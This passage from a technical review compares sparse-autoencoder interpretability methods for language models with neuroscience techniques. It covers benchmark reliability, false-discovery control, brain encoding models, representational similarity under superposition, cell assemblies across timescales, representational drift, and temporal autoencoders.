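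A latent's reading direction determines when it is active, and interpretability scores depend on when it is active. Two of the three baselines still trained their reading directions, so the fairest comparison for these scores is the third, which used random ones. Only about 30 per cent of its latents scored above 0.7. However, when identifying concepts from a single latent, it achieved about three-fifths of the trained autoencoder's improvement over guessing. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance.

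The experiment is strong evidence that a high score does not prove a dictionary has found the network's features, but much weaker evidence that trained autoencoders learn nothing. Korznikov and colleagues present it as a criticism of the evaluations.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found further problems with some of the evaluations in SAEBench, a widely used collection. Two measures gave autoencoders lower scores as training went on. When Chanin compared four similar Matryoshka designs, each trained from three seeds, only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished them, and four of those 7 measured reconstruction. Several of the others ranked a different design first for each seed. The most reliable measure of feature quality used 113 datasets, while the original version of that test, which is still in SAEBench, used five.

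### Controlling false discoveries

If a researcher tests 32,000 latents for a link with sentiment and accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false positive on each, about 1,600 will pass even if none is linked to sentiment. The knockoff method limits the share of such false discoveries. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applies it to a sparse autoencoder for Pythia-70M, a small language model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative.

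The method creates an artificial copy, or knockoff, of each latent. The copies have the same correlations with one another and with the other latents as the originals do, but they contain no additional information about the labels. A classifier then receives all the originals and copies and learns a weight β for each. Latent j gets the score

Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|

where β̃ⱼ is the weight of its copy. If the latent is irrelevant, it and its copy are interchangeable, so the score is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents that score below −t is therefore an estimate of how many irrelevant ones score above t. To keep false discoveries to about 10 per cent, the researcher chooses the smallest t for which

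(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active latents and selected 129 of them using a threshold of 0.158. The selection rule implies that at most 11 latents scored below −0.158.

Enkhbayar concludes that about 25 per cent of the tested latents carry genuine signal and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The test doesn't support the claim about the rest, because it only measures whether a latent adds information about one set of labels. A latent that perfectly identified French text would fail, since it wouldn't help predict whether an English review was positive. A latent can also pass without the language model using it. The 10 per cent limit applies to the average over many repetitions of the procedure, so it doesn't guarantee that at most 13 of these 129 latents are false positives.

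The guarantee depends on the copies having the right statistical distribution. Enkhbayar drew them from a bell-shaped distribution with the same averages and correlations as the latents. But sparse latents are often exactly zero and never negative, so the copies are not interchangeable with them. A similar problem arises when the Marčenko–Pastur bounds are applied to calcium signals. The calculation is correct, but the data violate its assumptions, so the number of discoveries may be wrong.

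### What each field can take from the other

Null models are the most useful thing interpretability researchers can borrow from neuroscience, but some need adapting. Korznikov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 500 million tokens in a layer of 2,304 dimensions. The upper Marčenko–Pastur bound for that much data is about 1.004, so practically any correlation in the layer would count as significant. The open question is whether activations contain sparse features beyond what their correlations imply. A better null model would be random activity with the same correlations but no sparse structure. If an autoencoder trained on that activity found equally convincing latents, the evaluation would be flawed.

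Korznikov and colleagues also cite work by Heap and colleagues, who found apparently interpretable latents in transformers with random, untrained weights. A random network is an imperfect null model because it still passes on the structure of its input text, so latents that respond to particular words could appear even though the network has learned nothing. Comparison with a random network is most useful for latents that are supposed to represent something more abstract.

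Planted patterns are useful for testing methods in both fields, and each field's tests cover conditions that the other's miss. The assembly tests varied the overlap, the noise and the amount of data, but their assemblies were almost never active together. The autoencoder tests had 20 or more features active at once, but no noise apart from interference. An assembly detector that scores well when one assembly is active at a time may fail in a brain that activates several at once. Interpretability researchers' data generators could test this with few changes.

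Researchers in both fields also need to report how much their findings change with the method. Mölter and colleagues could see that 27 assemblies was a doubtful answer because they had seven others to compare it with. Researchers using autoencoders can make a similar comparison by repeating the analysis with other seeds, dictionary sizes and types, and reporting whether the same latent, or at least the same subspace, returns. A feature that appears in only one dictionary needs other evidence.

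However, the methods fail for different reasons in the two fields. Neuroscientists record a small share of the neurons, for a limited time and through a noisy signal, so they may miss an assembly because too few of its members were in the recording. Interpretability researchers can read every activation exactly, generate as much data as their computing budget allows, and inspect all the weights. In *SynthSAEBench*, no autoencoder recovered the features perfectly even with 200 million noiseless examples, which suggests that the problem lies more in the training objective and the autoencoder's design than in a shortage of data. Much of the statistical work on handling noisy recordings is therefore of little help with transformers, though it is useful when researchers fit sparse autoencoders to brain recordings.

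Neuroscientists have comparable access only in simulations. *Cortical cell assemblies and their underlying connectivity* describes a detailed model of 211,712 cortical neurons. Researchers detected assemblies from the model's activity and could compare them with its full wiring. Researchers studying a transformer can make that kind of comparison directly in the system they want to explain.

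## Sparse dictionaries applied to brain data and to brain–model comparison

Neuroscientists now fit sparse dictionaries to recordings of brain activity, and also use sparse features from artificial networks to predict such recordings. In both cases, they need an outside check on whether the features mean anything.

### Separating overlapping signals in single neurons

Midbrain dopamine neurons often fire when an animal receives an unexpected reward. Researchers usually interpret this response as an error signal for learning about value, but its earliest part may only signal salience, meaning that something noticeable has happened. The two signals overlap in time, so counting spikes over a fixed window mixes them.

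Tolooshams, Matias and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable deep learning for deconvolutional analysis of neural signals*, separated them with a dictionary whose entries are shapes in time instead of patterns across neurons. Their method, DUNL (deconvolutional unrolled neural learning), models a neuron's expected activity in one trial as

μ = g(a + Σₖ hₖ ∗ xₖ)

Each kernel hₖ is a short response shape, such as a sharp burst. Each code xₖ has one entry per time step, and its few nonzero entries show when events occur and how strong they are. The asterisk stands for convolution, which places a scaled copy of the kernel at each event and adds the copies where they overlap. The baseline is a, and g converts the total into a rate suited to spikes or fluorescence.

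A standard sparse autoencoder computes its latents in one step. DUNL's encoder repeats a sparse-coding step many times, each time comparing the current reconstruction with the data and correcting the codes. Overlapping events can therefore compete to account for the same spikes.

In the main experiment, 40 dopamine neurons in mice responded to rewards of 0.1 to 20 microlitres. In some trials, an odour came 1.5 seconds before the reward, without indicating its size. Tolooshams and colleagues gave DUNL the times of the odours and rewards, but not the reward sizes. They set it to learn one odour kernel and two reward kernels, shared by all the neurons. The strength of one reward kernel hardly changed with reward size, while that of the other rose steeply. That second kernel's strength tracked reward size better than the average firing rate did, even when they moved the averaging window to leave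 out the earliest spikes.

Withholding the reward sizes made this a fair test of whether the codes mean anything. However, the researchers chose two reward kernels because earlier work had proposed two components, so the result can't show that there are exactly two. They also judged rival methods, including principal component analysis, partly by whether they produced a salience component and a value component, which assumes that the expected answer is correct. The result isn't an example of superposition either, because a 600-millisecond response in 25-millisecond bins has 24 dimensions, far more than the two components.

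The separation was less clean in calcium recordings of 56 dopamine neurons, where the slow response to the odour had not faded when the reward arrived three seconds later. The codes outperformed a simple average only when the researchers added all the reward codes together, an improvement they attribute to removing the remaining odour response.

DUNL's task is harder when it must also find the event times. In one test, a device moved rats' whiskers 16 times per trial, and DUNL had to detect the movements from spikes in the thalamus. It explained about 16 per cent of the variance, compared with 11 to 15 per cent for regression models that were given the true times. DUNL detected events more reliably when it required all the neurons to share the same event times, since one neuron may miss an event that the group registers.

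The dictionary is overcomplete here because each kernel can start at almost any time step, so two kernels provide nearly twice as many entries as there are time steps. In simulations with two kernels and random event times, 25 training trials were enough to detect about 80 per cent of events to within two time bins. In another simulation with five true kernels, learning more than five barely improved the fit and produced near-duplicates. This suggests a practical way to choose the size of a dictionary, although the five kernels were orthogonal, which made the problem easier. Two kernels with similar shapes that always occur together would be impossible to tell apart.

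The researcher's settings also limit what kind of mixing DUNL can find. With one kernel per neuron, it can show how neurons differ but not whether a neuron combines several signals. Tolooshams and colleagues used this setting for 770 neurons in the mouse olfactory cortex and found four broad types of response to an odour pulse. *Perception and neural representation of intermittent odor stimuli in mice* describes a later analysis with the same setting.

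Ba, Matias and Tolooshams (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare neurons that carry several signals with polysemantic units in language models. They note that a person has to label the components in both cases, and they ask whether these are the true components. In a relevant control from the DUNL experiments, recordings from the striatum included an optical fibre that carried no brain signal, and DUNL returned kernels with almost no amplitude for it. This suggests that DUNL avoids false discoveries in pure noise, but it can't show that the method divides a real signal correctly.

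### A sparse autoencoder inside a decoder of mouse vision

In *Beyond Black Boxes*, Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025) worked with POYO+, a transformer trained on data from 256 mice to predict what a mouse is seeing or doing from calcium recordings of its visual cortex. They trained a TopK autoencoder on the transformer's 64-dimensional output vectors and inserted it just before the final prediction step. The autoencoder had 192 latents, of which 20 could be active at once.

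The analysis focused on striped patterns that drifted in one of eight directions at one of five temporal frequencies. The original transformer identified each property with about 45 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 12.5 per cent for direction and 20 per cent for frequency. With the autoencoder in place, accuracy stayed above 40 per cent. A typical latent responded to about 40 per cent of the 40 combinations of direction and frequency, compared with 90 per cent for a typical dimension of the original vectors. The latents were therefore more selective than the original dimensions, but much less selective than concept cells.

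Freeman and colleagues tested whether the latents mattered by setting some of them to zero. Zeroing those tuned to one direction mainly reduced accuracy for that direction. They also studied latents associated with SST and VIP cells, two types of inhibitory neuron, although nobody had trained the transformer to identify cell types. Zeroing the SST latents reduced a classifier's accuracy for SST cells from 0.73 to 0.56 and left its accuracy for VIP cells unchanged.

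The drop for SST cells is unsurprising, because the researchers had chosen latents that helped identify them. The unchanged VIP result is more informative. Accuracy for SST cells did not collapse completely, which Freeman and colleagues attribute to latents that carry information about both cell types. They also compared the latents with known biology. VIP cells are strongly tuned to direction, with inhibitory responses to many directions. Across eight separately trained autoencoders, the VIP latents had more negative weights for direction than the SST latents.

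These interventions changed only the transformer. The latents estimate features of a network trained on brain data, and the mice's visual cortex may represent the same information differently. The 40 stimulus combinations could also each have their own dimension in a 64-dimensional space, so the task itself gives no reason to expect superposition.

*BrainExplore* (2025) fits dictionaries directly to human brain scans using sparse autoencoders, principal component analysis, independent component analysis and non-negative matrix factorisation. Software finds the images that most strongly activate each component, matches the component to a concept and scores the match. Pooling all four methods produced thousands of interpretable patterns. However, some of these matches could arise by chance, as similar matches did in language-model dictionaries with random directions.

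### Predicting brain responses to language

Much of the work connecting language models to brains uses *encoding models*. People read or hear sentences in a scanner that measures changes in blood oxygen in small volumes of tissue, called voxels. Researchers give the same text to a language model and fit each voxel's responses with a weighted sum of the model's activations. They then test the fit on held-out text. Encoding models predict brain responses reliably, but their weights are hard to interpret.

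Zeng and Gallant (2025), in *Disentangling Superpositions*, trace part of the difficulty to superposition. The three directions set 120 degrees apart show the problem. If a voxel's regression weights point along the first direction, w₁, one can say that the first feature excites the voxel. Because w₁ equals −w₂ − w₃, one can equally say that the other two features suppress it. Both descriptions give identical predictions.

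Zeng and Gallant's Sparse Concept Encoding Model converts each dense word embedding into a longer, sparse vector in which each entry should correspond to one concept. According to the Gallant Lab, it predicts brain responses as well as dense models do. Its results are also easier to interpret. For example, the researchers could separate the representations of time, space and number, which overlap in the cortex.

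Equal accuracy is roughly what the algebra of a sparse autoencoder would lead one to expect. The autoencoder rebuilds the activations as ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec, so a prediction that weights the activations by v becomes

v·ĥ = (W_decᵀ v)·z + constant

This is a weighted sum of the latents z. If the reconstruction is good and there is enough brain data, the latents should predict nearly everything the dense activations can. The algebra doesn't guarantee that a few latents will be enough to predict each voxel, or that those latents will be interpretable.

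Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, tested both. They used scans made with an unusually strong 7-tesla magnet while eight people heard 200 varied sentences three times each. They passed the same sentences through Gemma 2 2B and averaged each latent over the tokens of a sentence. They included the sentence's *surprisal*, a measure of how improbable its words were under the model, as a separate predictor. For each voxel, one regression selected a few latents and another fitted their weights.

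A Matryoshka autoencoder with about 32,000 latents predicted the voxels about as well as the 2,304 dense dimensions did, using an average of 18 latents per voxel. A JumpReLU autoencoder did slightly worse. All three outperformed a control that paired the brain responses with features from the wrong sentences.

Some voxels respond most strongly to sentences that are hard to process. Surprisal alone predicted their responses, and neither the latents nor the dense activations improved the prediction. The model's features did improve predictions for voxels that respond more strongly to abstract or concrete sentences. Across the eight people, a latent for locations and scenes helped predict 156 of the 160 "abstract" voxels, always with a negative weight. Earlier work had described these voxels using human ratings of the sentences, so the agreement is independent evidence that the latent's label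 is sensible.

Lepori and colleagues found a cluster of 32 voxels that earlier analyses had not explained and that shared ten latents, several of which responded to people, relationships or pronouns. They then searched another 1,490 unexplained voxels for the same pattern of weights on those latents, without using the voxels' locations. In the five people with enough matching voxels to analyse, 143 of the 178 matches were in a part of the left temporoparietal junction that earlier studies had linked to reasoning about other people's minds. Among voxels that the ten latents predicted well but with a different pattern of weights, only 20 of 86 were in that area. The link is only suggestive, because the participants had not done a separate task to locate this function in their own brains. Even so, the voxels' locations provided an independent check, since they were not used to select the latents.

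Labels can also mislead. One of the two latents selected most often in the language areas is active on the first token of a text, so its average over a sentence depends on the number of tokens. Because all the sentences had the same number of words, this average indirectly indicated whether they contained rare words, which the model splits into several tokens. The latent was a useful predictor because of the averaging, which a description of its strongest activations would not have shown.

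The regressions in the language areas strongly favoured the first 128 latents of the Matryoshka dictionary, which are about 0.4 per cent of the total and capture the most general information in the model's activations. Lepori and colleagues take this as evidence that the language areas and the model share broad features more than fine-grained ones. They also found that latents selected for a voxel in one language area predicted voxels in other areas almost as well as they predicted voxels in the same area.

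The preference for general features may simply reflect the size of a voxel, which contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. If one neuron responds to poodles and others to terriers or spaniels, their combined signal will look like a response to dogs. The neurons could therefore represent fine-grained features that the scans don't show. Similarly, finding 18 latents per voxel doesn't suggest that any single neuron responds to 18 things.

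*Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) divides the latents of GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B into types, using a classification that human judges checked. Semantic latents alone recovered 94 per cent of the best prediction performance, well above baselines with the same amount of variance. However, the best performance was itself modest, with a reported correlation of 0.285.

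Sparse features have mainly made encoding models easier to interpret, without making them much more accurate. As Lepori and colleagues point out, a latent can serve this purpose without playing any part in the language model's own computation. It only has to be a describable property of the text that helps predict the brain's response.

### Why identical features can produce different activity

Researchers also compare whole systems without interpreting individual units. In *representational similarity analysis*, they present the same stimuli to two systems. For each system, they calculate how similar its responses are for every pair of stimuli. The score is the correlation between the two sets of similarities.

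In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues show that this score can be low even if the two systems represent exactly the same features. Let the systems have activities h_a = W_a f and h_b = W_b f, with the same feature values f. If the features are uncorrelated and equally variable, and there are many stimuli, the score approaches

Tr(G_a G_b) / √(Tr(G_a²) Tr(G_b²)), where G = WᵀW

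G is the table of dot products between every pair of feature directions. The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two systems' tables. The feature values no longer appear, so the score depends only on how each system's directions are arranged.

If both systems have m neurons and n features, and their directions are random and independent, the expected score is approximately

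m / (m + n − 2 + μ₄/σ⁴)

Here σ² is the variance of the entries of W and μ₄ is their average fourth power. For normally distributed entries, μ₄/σ⁴ is 3. With 1,000 features in 100 neurons, the score is 100/1,101, or about 0.09. When there are far fewer neurons than features, the score is close to m/n.

The same number follows from the two tables. If all the directions have length one, each table has 1,000 ones on its diagonal. The other 999,000 entries are interference, typically about 0.1 in size, so their squares add up to about 9,990. The diagonals match, so they contribute 1,000 to the numerator. The interference in one table is unrelated to the interference in the other, so it cancels out there. The ratio is therefore about 1,000/10,990, or 0.09.

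In this example, interference between features that overlap differently in the two systems lowers the score. Polysemantic neurons alone don't lower it, because rotating all of a system's directions together doesn't change G.

A pair with fewer shared features can therefore score higher because it is less compressed. Suppose two other systems each have 200 neurons and also represent 1,000 features, but share only 700 of them. Only the shared part of the diagonal matches, so the expected score is 0.7 × 200/1,201, or about 0.12.

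| | Identical features, more compressed | Partly shared features, less compressed |
|---|---|---|
| Features in each system | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Features in common | 1,000 | 700 |
| Neurons in each system | 100 | 200 |
| Expected score from neural activity | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Score from perfectly recovered features | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The bottom row reverses the order because recovering the features removes the differences in how the systems encode them. This assumes that few enough features are active at once for sparse recovery to work. Liu, Issa and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations where 70 to 100 per cent of features were shared.

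They then tested recovery by training pairs of systems to compress 1,024 features, of which 32 or 64 were active at a time. When the decoders learned from the true features, the recovered latents scored close to 1, as long as the layer was at least as wide as the compressed sensing formula requires. Autoencoders trained only on the neural activity scored fairly close to this, but the researchers had given them the correct sparsity and number of features. Nobody knows either value for a brain, and feature splitting or absorption could make the dictionaries of two identical systems differ.

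The theory also assumes that the two systems arrange their features independently. *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* gives some reason to expect different arrangements, drawing on results showing that networks trained to classify recover the underlying features only up to a linear mixing. But Liu, Issa and colleagues note that some kinds of visual tuning, such as responses to faces, are very similar across individuals and species. If two brains arrange their features similarly, ordinary similarity scores would be less misleading.

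The same researchers also compared layers of two image models, DINO and CLIP, using 50,000 photographs. For most pairs of layers, one model's latents predicted the other model's activity better than the first model's raw activations did. This result fits superposition, but the two predictors were trained differently. The researchers trained the autoencoders for each pair jointly, partly to reconstruct each layer's activity from the other layer's latents. For the raw activations, they fitted only a linear regression. Some of the latents' advantage could therefore come from training a more flexible predictor on the relationship being tested, even though the test used held-out photographs.

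### Predicting the human visual cortex

Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, extended the comparison to human brains. They began with measures that pair up individual units. These measures are sensitive to both rotation and superposition. For example, a neuron that responds to one feature correlates at only 0.58 with a neuron that mixes this feature equally with two others.

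The small networks compressed 64 known features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Two networks that started from different random weights arranged the same features differently, and hardly any neuron in one correlated above 0.5 with a neuron in the other. Comparing latents instead of neurons raised the alignment between networks with 16 or 32 neurons but lowered it between those with 8. The two 8-neuron networks shared fewer features, which may explain the drop.

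They repeated the test with pairs of image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights. Alignment rose in a deep layer of ResNet50, a convolutional network, and in both tested layers of a vision transformer. It fell in an intermediate layer of ResNet50, perhaps because the features there were already fairly separate and the autoencoder mainly added reconstruction errors.

For the brain comparison, Longon and colleagues used scans of four people who had each seen 10,000 photographs of natural scenes three times. They predicted the responses of voxels in the higher visual areas from a network's activations and, separately, from its latents. For the person they report in detail, using the latents instead of the activations raised the prediction score by 13.9 per cent for ResNet50 and by 3.5 per cent for the vision transformer. The other three showed very similar patterns.

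These are useful gains for such noisy data. In the language studies, sparse features only matched dense ones, but the studies differed in their networks, autoencoders and regressions. Lepori and colleagues also had only 200 sentences for selecting from tens of thousands of latents, and a real advantage of sparse features could easily disappear with so little data.

### Superposition in the network, the brain or the scanner

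Longon and colleagues suggest that the recovered features may be closer to what the brain represents than the network's original neurons are. This is plausible, but the improvement provides little evidence that the brain uses superposition, because they applied the autoencoder only to the network. They considered the brain data too limited to train a reliable autoencoder.

The example of three features in two dimensions illustrates the problem. Suppose a network represents the features this way and a voxel responds only to the first. If the features are uncorrelated and equally variable, the best linear prediction from the network's two dimensions gives them weights of ⅔, −⅓ and −⅓, and explains two-thirds of the voxel's variance. If the features rarely occur together, a sparse decoder can recover them almost exactly and explain nearly all of the variance. The sparse decoder predicts the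 voxel better even though the voxel has no superposition.

Prediction can also improve when neither system has superposition. For example, a network might have one unit whose activity h varies uniformly between −1 and 1, and a voxel might respond with ReLU(h). A linear regression on h would explain 80 per cent of the voxel's variance, a correlation of about 0.89. An autoencoder could represent the unit with two latents, ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h), and a regression on these would predict the voxel perfectly. The correlation would rise by about 12 per cent, similar to the gain for ResNet50, only because the latents added a useful nonlinearity.

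Longon and colleagues used untrained autoencoders of the same size as a control, to test whether more dimensions and more sparsity are enough to improve alignment. A trained autoencoder could still place its thresholds more usefully than an untrained one without recovering the network's true features. The researchers acknowledge that a trained autoencoder may construct new representations instead of disentangling existing ones. A stricter control would be an equally large nonlinear expansion, trained to rebuild the same activations but without a sparsity limit. If it predicted the voxels as well as the sparse autoencoder did, sparsity would not explain the improvement.

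Even a perfect match between the features recovered from brains and networks would not show that the two share a coding principle. Researchers use sparse recovery to compare which features each system represents, regardless of how it arranges them. Both systems could represent the same properties of photographs because photographs have those properties, even if one gives each feature its own neuron and the other packs features into overlapping directions.

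Each voxel in a brain scan pools many neurons, so it would respond to many features even if every neuron represented only one. The higher visual areas in these scans contain 7,000 to 9,000 voxels per person. Any larger number of features would have to share dimensions in the data, however the neurons encode them. An autoencoder that separated these features would undo the scanner's mixing as well as any mixing in the brain.

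Recording individual neurons avoids the pooling, but sampling creates a similar problem. A few hundred recorded neurons may represent more features than their number, even if the full population of millions has a separate dimension for each feature.

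## Repeated recordings and activity that unfolds in time

A recording misses most neurons, and it can also miss how activity changes over time. Researchers who compare neurons only within the same time bin can't detect neurons that fire one after another, and they can't tell from a single session whether the same neurons will respond next week. Similar gaps arise when researchers analyse a transformer one token at a time or study only one version of it.

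### Timescales of assemblies

A receiving cell can add up its inputs over about 10 to 30 milliseconds, which is one reason to define an assembly by nearly simultaneous firing. Lopes-dos-Santos and colleagues note that spike timing affects synapses over a similar interval and that one cycle of the gamma rhythm, a fast oscillation in brain activity, lasts about as long. Buzsáki proposed in *Neural syntax* that such rhythms divide activity into packets, and that slower rhythms group the packets into longer sequences. For example, one cycle of an 8-hertz rhythm can contain five cycles of a 40-hertz rhythm.

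The order in which neurons fire can matter too. Place cells are hippocampal neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location, so they fire one after another as a rat runs through a maze. When the rat rests afterwards, the same patterns often recur, which neuroscientists call replay. Many replay events occur during sharp wave ripples, brief bursts of oscillation at 100 to 200 hertz. *Memory engram stability and flexibility* (Zaki and Cai, 2024) reviews experiments in which disrupting ripples impaired memory storage and lengthening them improved it. Replay usually continues for an hour or a few hours after the experience, although one study detected it for up to ten.

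Some plasticity also works over longer intervals than Hebb's rule implies. Bittner and colleagues found that one strong, prolonged depolarisation in a hippocampal cell can strengthen inputs that were active several seconds before or after it, and can immediately give the cell a place field. Neurons linked in this way need not all fire within a single 30-millisecond window.

### Searching over time lags

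Russo and Durstewitz (2017), in *Cell assemblies at multiple time scales with arbitrary lag constellations*, developed a detection method that doesn't fix the timescale or the order in advance. It divides the recording into T bins and counts how often neuron B fires l bins after neuron A. If the two neurons are independent and their firing rates are steady, the expected count is

(spikes of A × spikes of B) / (T − l)

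Suppose neurons A and B each fire 200 times in 10,000 bins. If they fire independently, the expected count of paired spikes is about 4 at any short lag. If B instead follows A by three bins 60 times, the count at a lag of three is about 60, while the count within the same bin stays near 4. A method that counts only spikes in the same bin would miss this relationship. Wider bins might capture it but would lose the order in which the neurons fired.

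Shared changes in firing rate can also raise these counts. If both neurons become more active whenever the animal moves, B will often fire soon after A, and A about as often soon after B, even if neither affects the other. Russo and Durstewitz therefore subtract the count at the opposite lag, which removes most of this effect, and test the difference. For neurons that fire in the same bin, they subtract the count at a lag of two bins instead.

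After testing all pairs at all permitted lags, the algorithm treats each significant pair as a single unit and tests whether other neurons fire at a consistent time relative to it. It adds neurons until no more pass the test, then repeats the search with other bin widths. In simulated recordings of 50 neurons, it recovered five kinds of assembly, from precise synchrony to slow, ordered changes in firing rate. It wrongly assigned about 0.5 per cent of neurons to any one assembly.

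In recordings from rats, the timescales differed by brain area:

| Area | Typical timescale of assemblies |
|---|---|
| Entorhinal cortex | 15–50 milliseconds |
| Anterior cingulate cortex | 120–700 milliseconds |
| Hippocampal area CA1 | 30–1,500 milliseconds |

The task also affected which assemblies appeared. In CA1, assemblies slower than 100 milliseconds appeared when rats had to alternate between two choices after a delay, but not when they explored freely. The fast assemblies mostly fired in synchrony, and some marked a place. The slower ones more often fired in sequence, and some marked an event such as a reward, wherever it occurred. The recordings came from separate experiments, so some of the differences between areas may reflect differences in procedure. Still, an analysis using a single bin width would have missed some of these assemblies.

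Lags are especially useful for comparing brain areas, because signals take time to travel. *Connecting the dots in the zona incerta* (Londei, Arena and colleagues, 2023) applied a version of the method to 289 neurons in the zona incerta, a small region below the thalamus, and to neurons in 24 other areas of the mouse brain. In one pair, a neuron in the visual thalamus followed a zona incerta neuron by 60 milliseconds. When Londei and colleagues shifted the recordings in time as a control, the algorithm never found more than two assemblies in a run. The control makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the order of firing doesn't show that one neuron influenced the other, because a third area could drive both with different delays.

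### How much a code changes over days and weeks

In the classic view of an engram, many of the cells active during an experience become active again when the animal recalls it. Recordings that follow the same cells for weeks have complicated this view by revealing *representational drift*, where the set of neurons that respond to something gradually changes while behaviour stays the same.

In one of the best-known examples, published in 2013, Yaniv Ziv and colleagues used calcium imaging to follow place cells in CA1 while mice repeatedly explored a familiar environment. Only about 15 to 25 per cent of the place cells active on one day were also active on any other given day. But these shared cells kept the same place fields, and there were enough of them to preserve an accurate map of the environment for weeks.

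Carl Schoonover and colleagues found a more thorough change in the mouse olfactory cortex in 2021. A linear classifier trained to identify odours from the first day's activity performed close to chance after 32 days. The general properties of the responses stayed the same, so the cortex had not stopped responding. Daily exposure to an odour slowed the drift in the responses to it.

Some apparent drift could come from the measurements or from changes in the animal's behaviour or attention. A microscope may lose track of a cell, or miss weak activity on one day and detect it on another. The animal may also run faster, pay less attention or sniff differently. A neuron with mixed selectivity would then respond differently to the same place or odour, even though its tuning to the full set of variables had not changed.

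Changes in excitability are another possible cause. Zaki and Cai describe evidence that neurons that are excitable before an experience are more likely to become part of the memory of it. In one study, spontaneous hippocampal activity predicted which cells would be active during learning two days later. If excitability rises and falls over days, different cells could be active each time the animal returns to the same place. Learning could also contribute, because storing new memories changes synapses that old memories also depend on.

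Drift can occur even without new learning. In simulated networks, Manz and Memmesheimer found that assemblies can exchange neurons through temporary overlap. In one simulation of 120 neurons, each neuron had a 3 per cent chance every three and a half simulated days of becoming less active for a while. A less active neuron can belong to two assemblies at once. When its activity recovers, it tends to drop out of one of them, possibly the one it started in. This shows that random fluctuations could produce drift, but not how much of the drift in real brains they cause.

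### How other areas could read a drifting code

If all the feature directions rotated together, representational similarity analysis would show a perfect match between the first and last days. But a downstream neuron with fixed connections would lose part of its signal. If the rotation were within the plane that contains the neuron's reading direction, the neuron's response to the feature would fall by half after 60 degrees and to zero after 90.

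One proposal is that downstream neurons rely mainly on the cells that remain stable, which could work for the place cells that Ziv and colleagues recorded. Another is that drift is mostly at right angles to downstream neurons' input weights, so it has little effect on their total input. The fixed classifier's failure on the olfactory data counts against both proposals, at least for linear readers in that area. However, the classifier learned from a sample of neurons, and the brain may use others.

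Downstream connections could also adjust as the code changes. Suppose an assembly of 20 neurons reliably makes another cell fire, and then a new neuron replaces one of the 20. The other 19 still activate the receiving cell at about the same time as the new neuron fires, so Hebbian plasticity strengthens the new neuron's connection to that cell. After many such replacements, none of the original neurons may remain, but the receiving cell still responds to the assembly. This works only if neurons are replaced slowly enough for the connections to adjust.

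Stable memory might not require stable assemblies. *Transient cell assembly networks encode stable spatial memories* (2017) describes a model in which place-cell assemblies form and last only a limited time before dissolving. The whole network can still preserve the layout of the environment because many assemblies contribute overlapping information about which places are connected.

### Layers, tokens and training steps

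"Time" in a transformer can mean the order of the layers that activity passes through for one token, the order of the tokens the model processes in a text, or the order of the training steps that change its weights.

A signal moving through a transformer's layers resembles one travelling between brain areas, but each layer has its own weights and runs once per token, and nothing flows back to an earlier layer. Token positions are the closest match to a sequence of experiences. However, a transformer stores the keys and values of each earlier token separately, and later tokens can retrieve them through attention, whereas a brain area has to carry recent information forward in its current activity or in changes to its synapses.

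A deployed transformer usually has fixed weights, so the same text produces the same activations next month as today, apart from small rounding differences. A feature may look different in a new context, but the weights that act on it stay the same. Drift therefore has no direct counterpart in a deployed model, and the nearest equivalent is the change from one training step to another.

### Features that persist across tokens

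A standard sparse autoencoder treats each token separately. Its training objective adds up the errors for individual tokens, so shuffling their activations would not change the total. Treating tokens separately is less limiting than studying one time bin in a brain, because attention has already brought information from earlier tokens into each activation. But when a topic lasts for a paragraph, the objective does not favor representing it with a latent that stays active throughout.

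In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) argue that this is why many latents respond to superficial patterns such as a capitalised first word. They assigned 20 per cent of the latents to high-level information. A term they added to the training objective rewards similar activity in these latents for neighbouring tokens from the same text and penalises it for tokens from different texts. The other latents account for what remains.

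On exam questions given to Gemma 2 2B, the new autoencoder was much better than standard ones at identifying a question's subject and which question a token came from. It identified parts of speech about as well as they did. The added term directly encourages matching tokens to questions, so that improvement is unsurprising. The improvement for subjects is better evidence because the training never used subject labels.

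Deciding in advance that a fifth of the latents should change slowly is still arbitrary. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) first measured persistence in standard autoencoders. For each latent, they compared how far the language model's activation extended along the latent's direction when the latent was active and some tokens later. If this value averages 1 over all text, rises to 5 when the latent is active and falls to 3 after ten tokens, half of the increase remains.

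The increase lasted longer in ordinary documents than in a control made of sentences from different documents, though its duration varied widely between latents. Earlier latent values also helped reconstruct later activations, but only when they came from the same document.

Luo and colleagues then trained an autoencoder that learns a separate timescale for each latent. At token t, latent j has the state

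hⱼ(t) = λⱼ hⱼ(t − 1) + (1 − λⱼ) aⱼ(t)

where aⱼ(t) is its value computed from the current token and λⱼ is a learned number between 0 and 0.999. The autoencoder reconstructs the activation from these states. With λ = 0.5, half of an earlier contribution remains after one token. With λ = 0.99, this takes about 69 tokens. Peter Földiák used a similar running average in 1991 in a theory of how visual neurons learn to recognise an object as it moves.

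Most latents learned short timescales, and a few learned long ones. On Gemma, the new autoencoder explained 73 per cent of the variance, the same as a standard BatchTopK autoencoder. The fast latents often responded to particular words or letters. The slow ones were more active at punctuation and conjunctions, and their states followed the subject of the text. A classifier that used the slowest latents identified the subject almost as well as one that used latents the researchers had selected using subject labels.

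The slow latents were harder to describe from their strongest activations, scoring 0.79 for interpretability on Gemma compared with 0.89 for the fast ones. The test may be at fault, because it relies on the text near the token where a latent is active, and a broad topic may not be obvious from any one place in the text.

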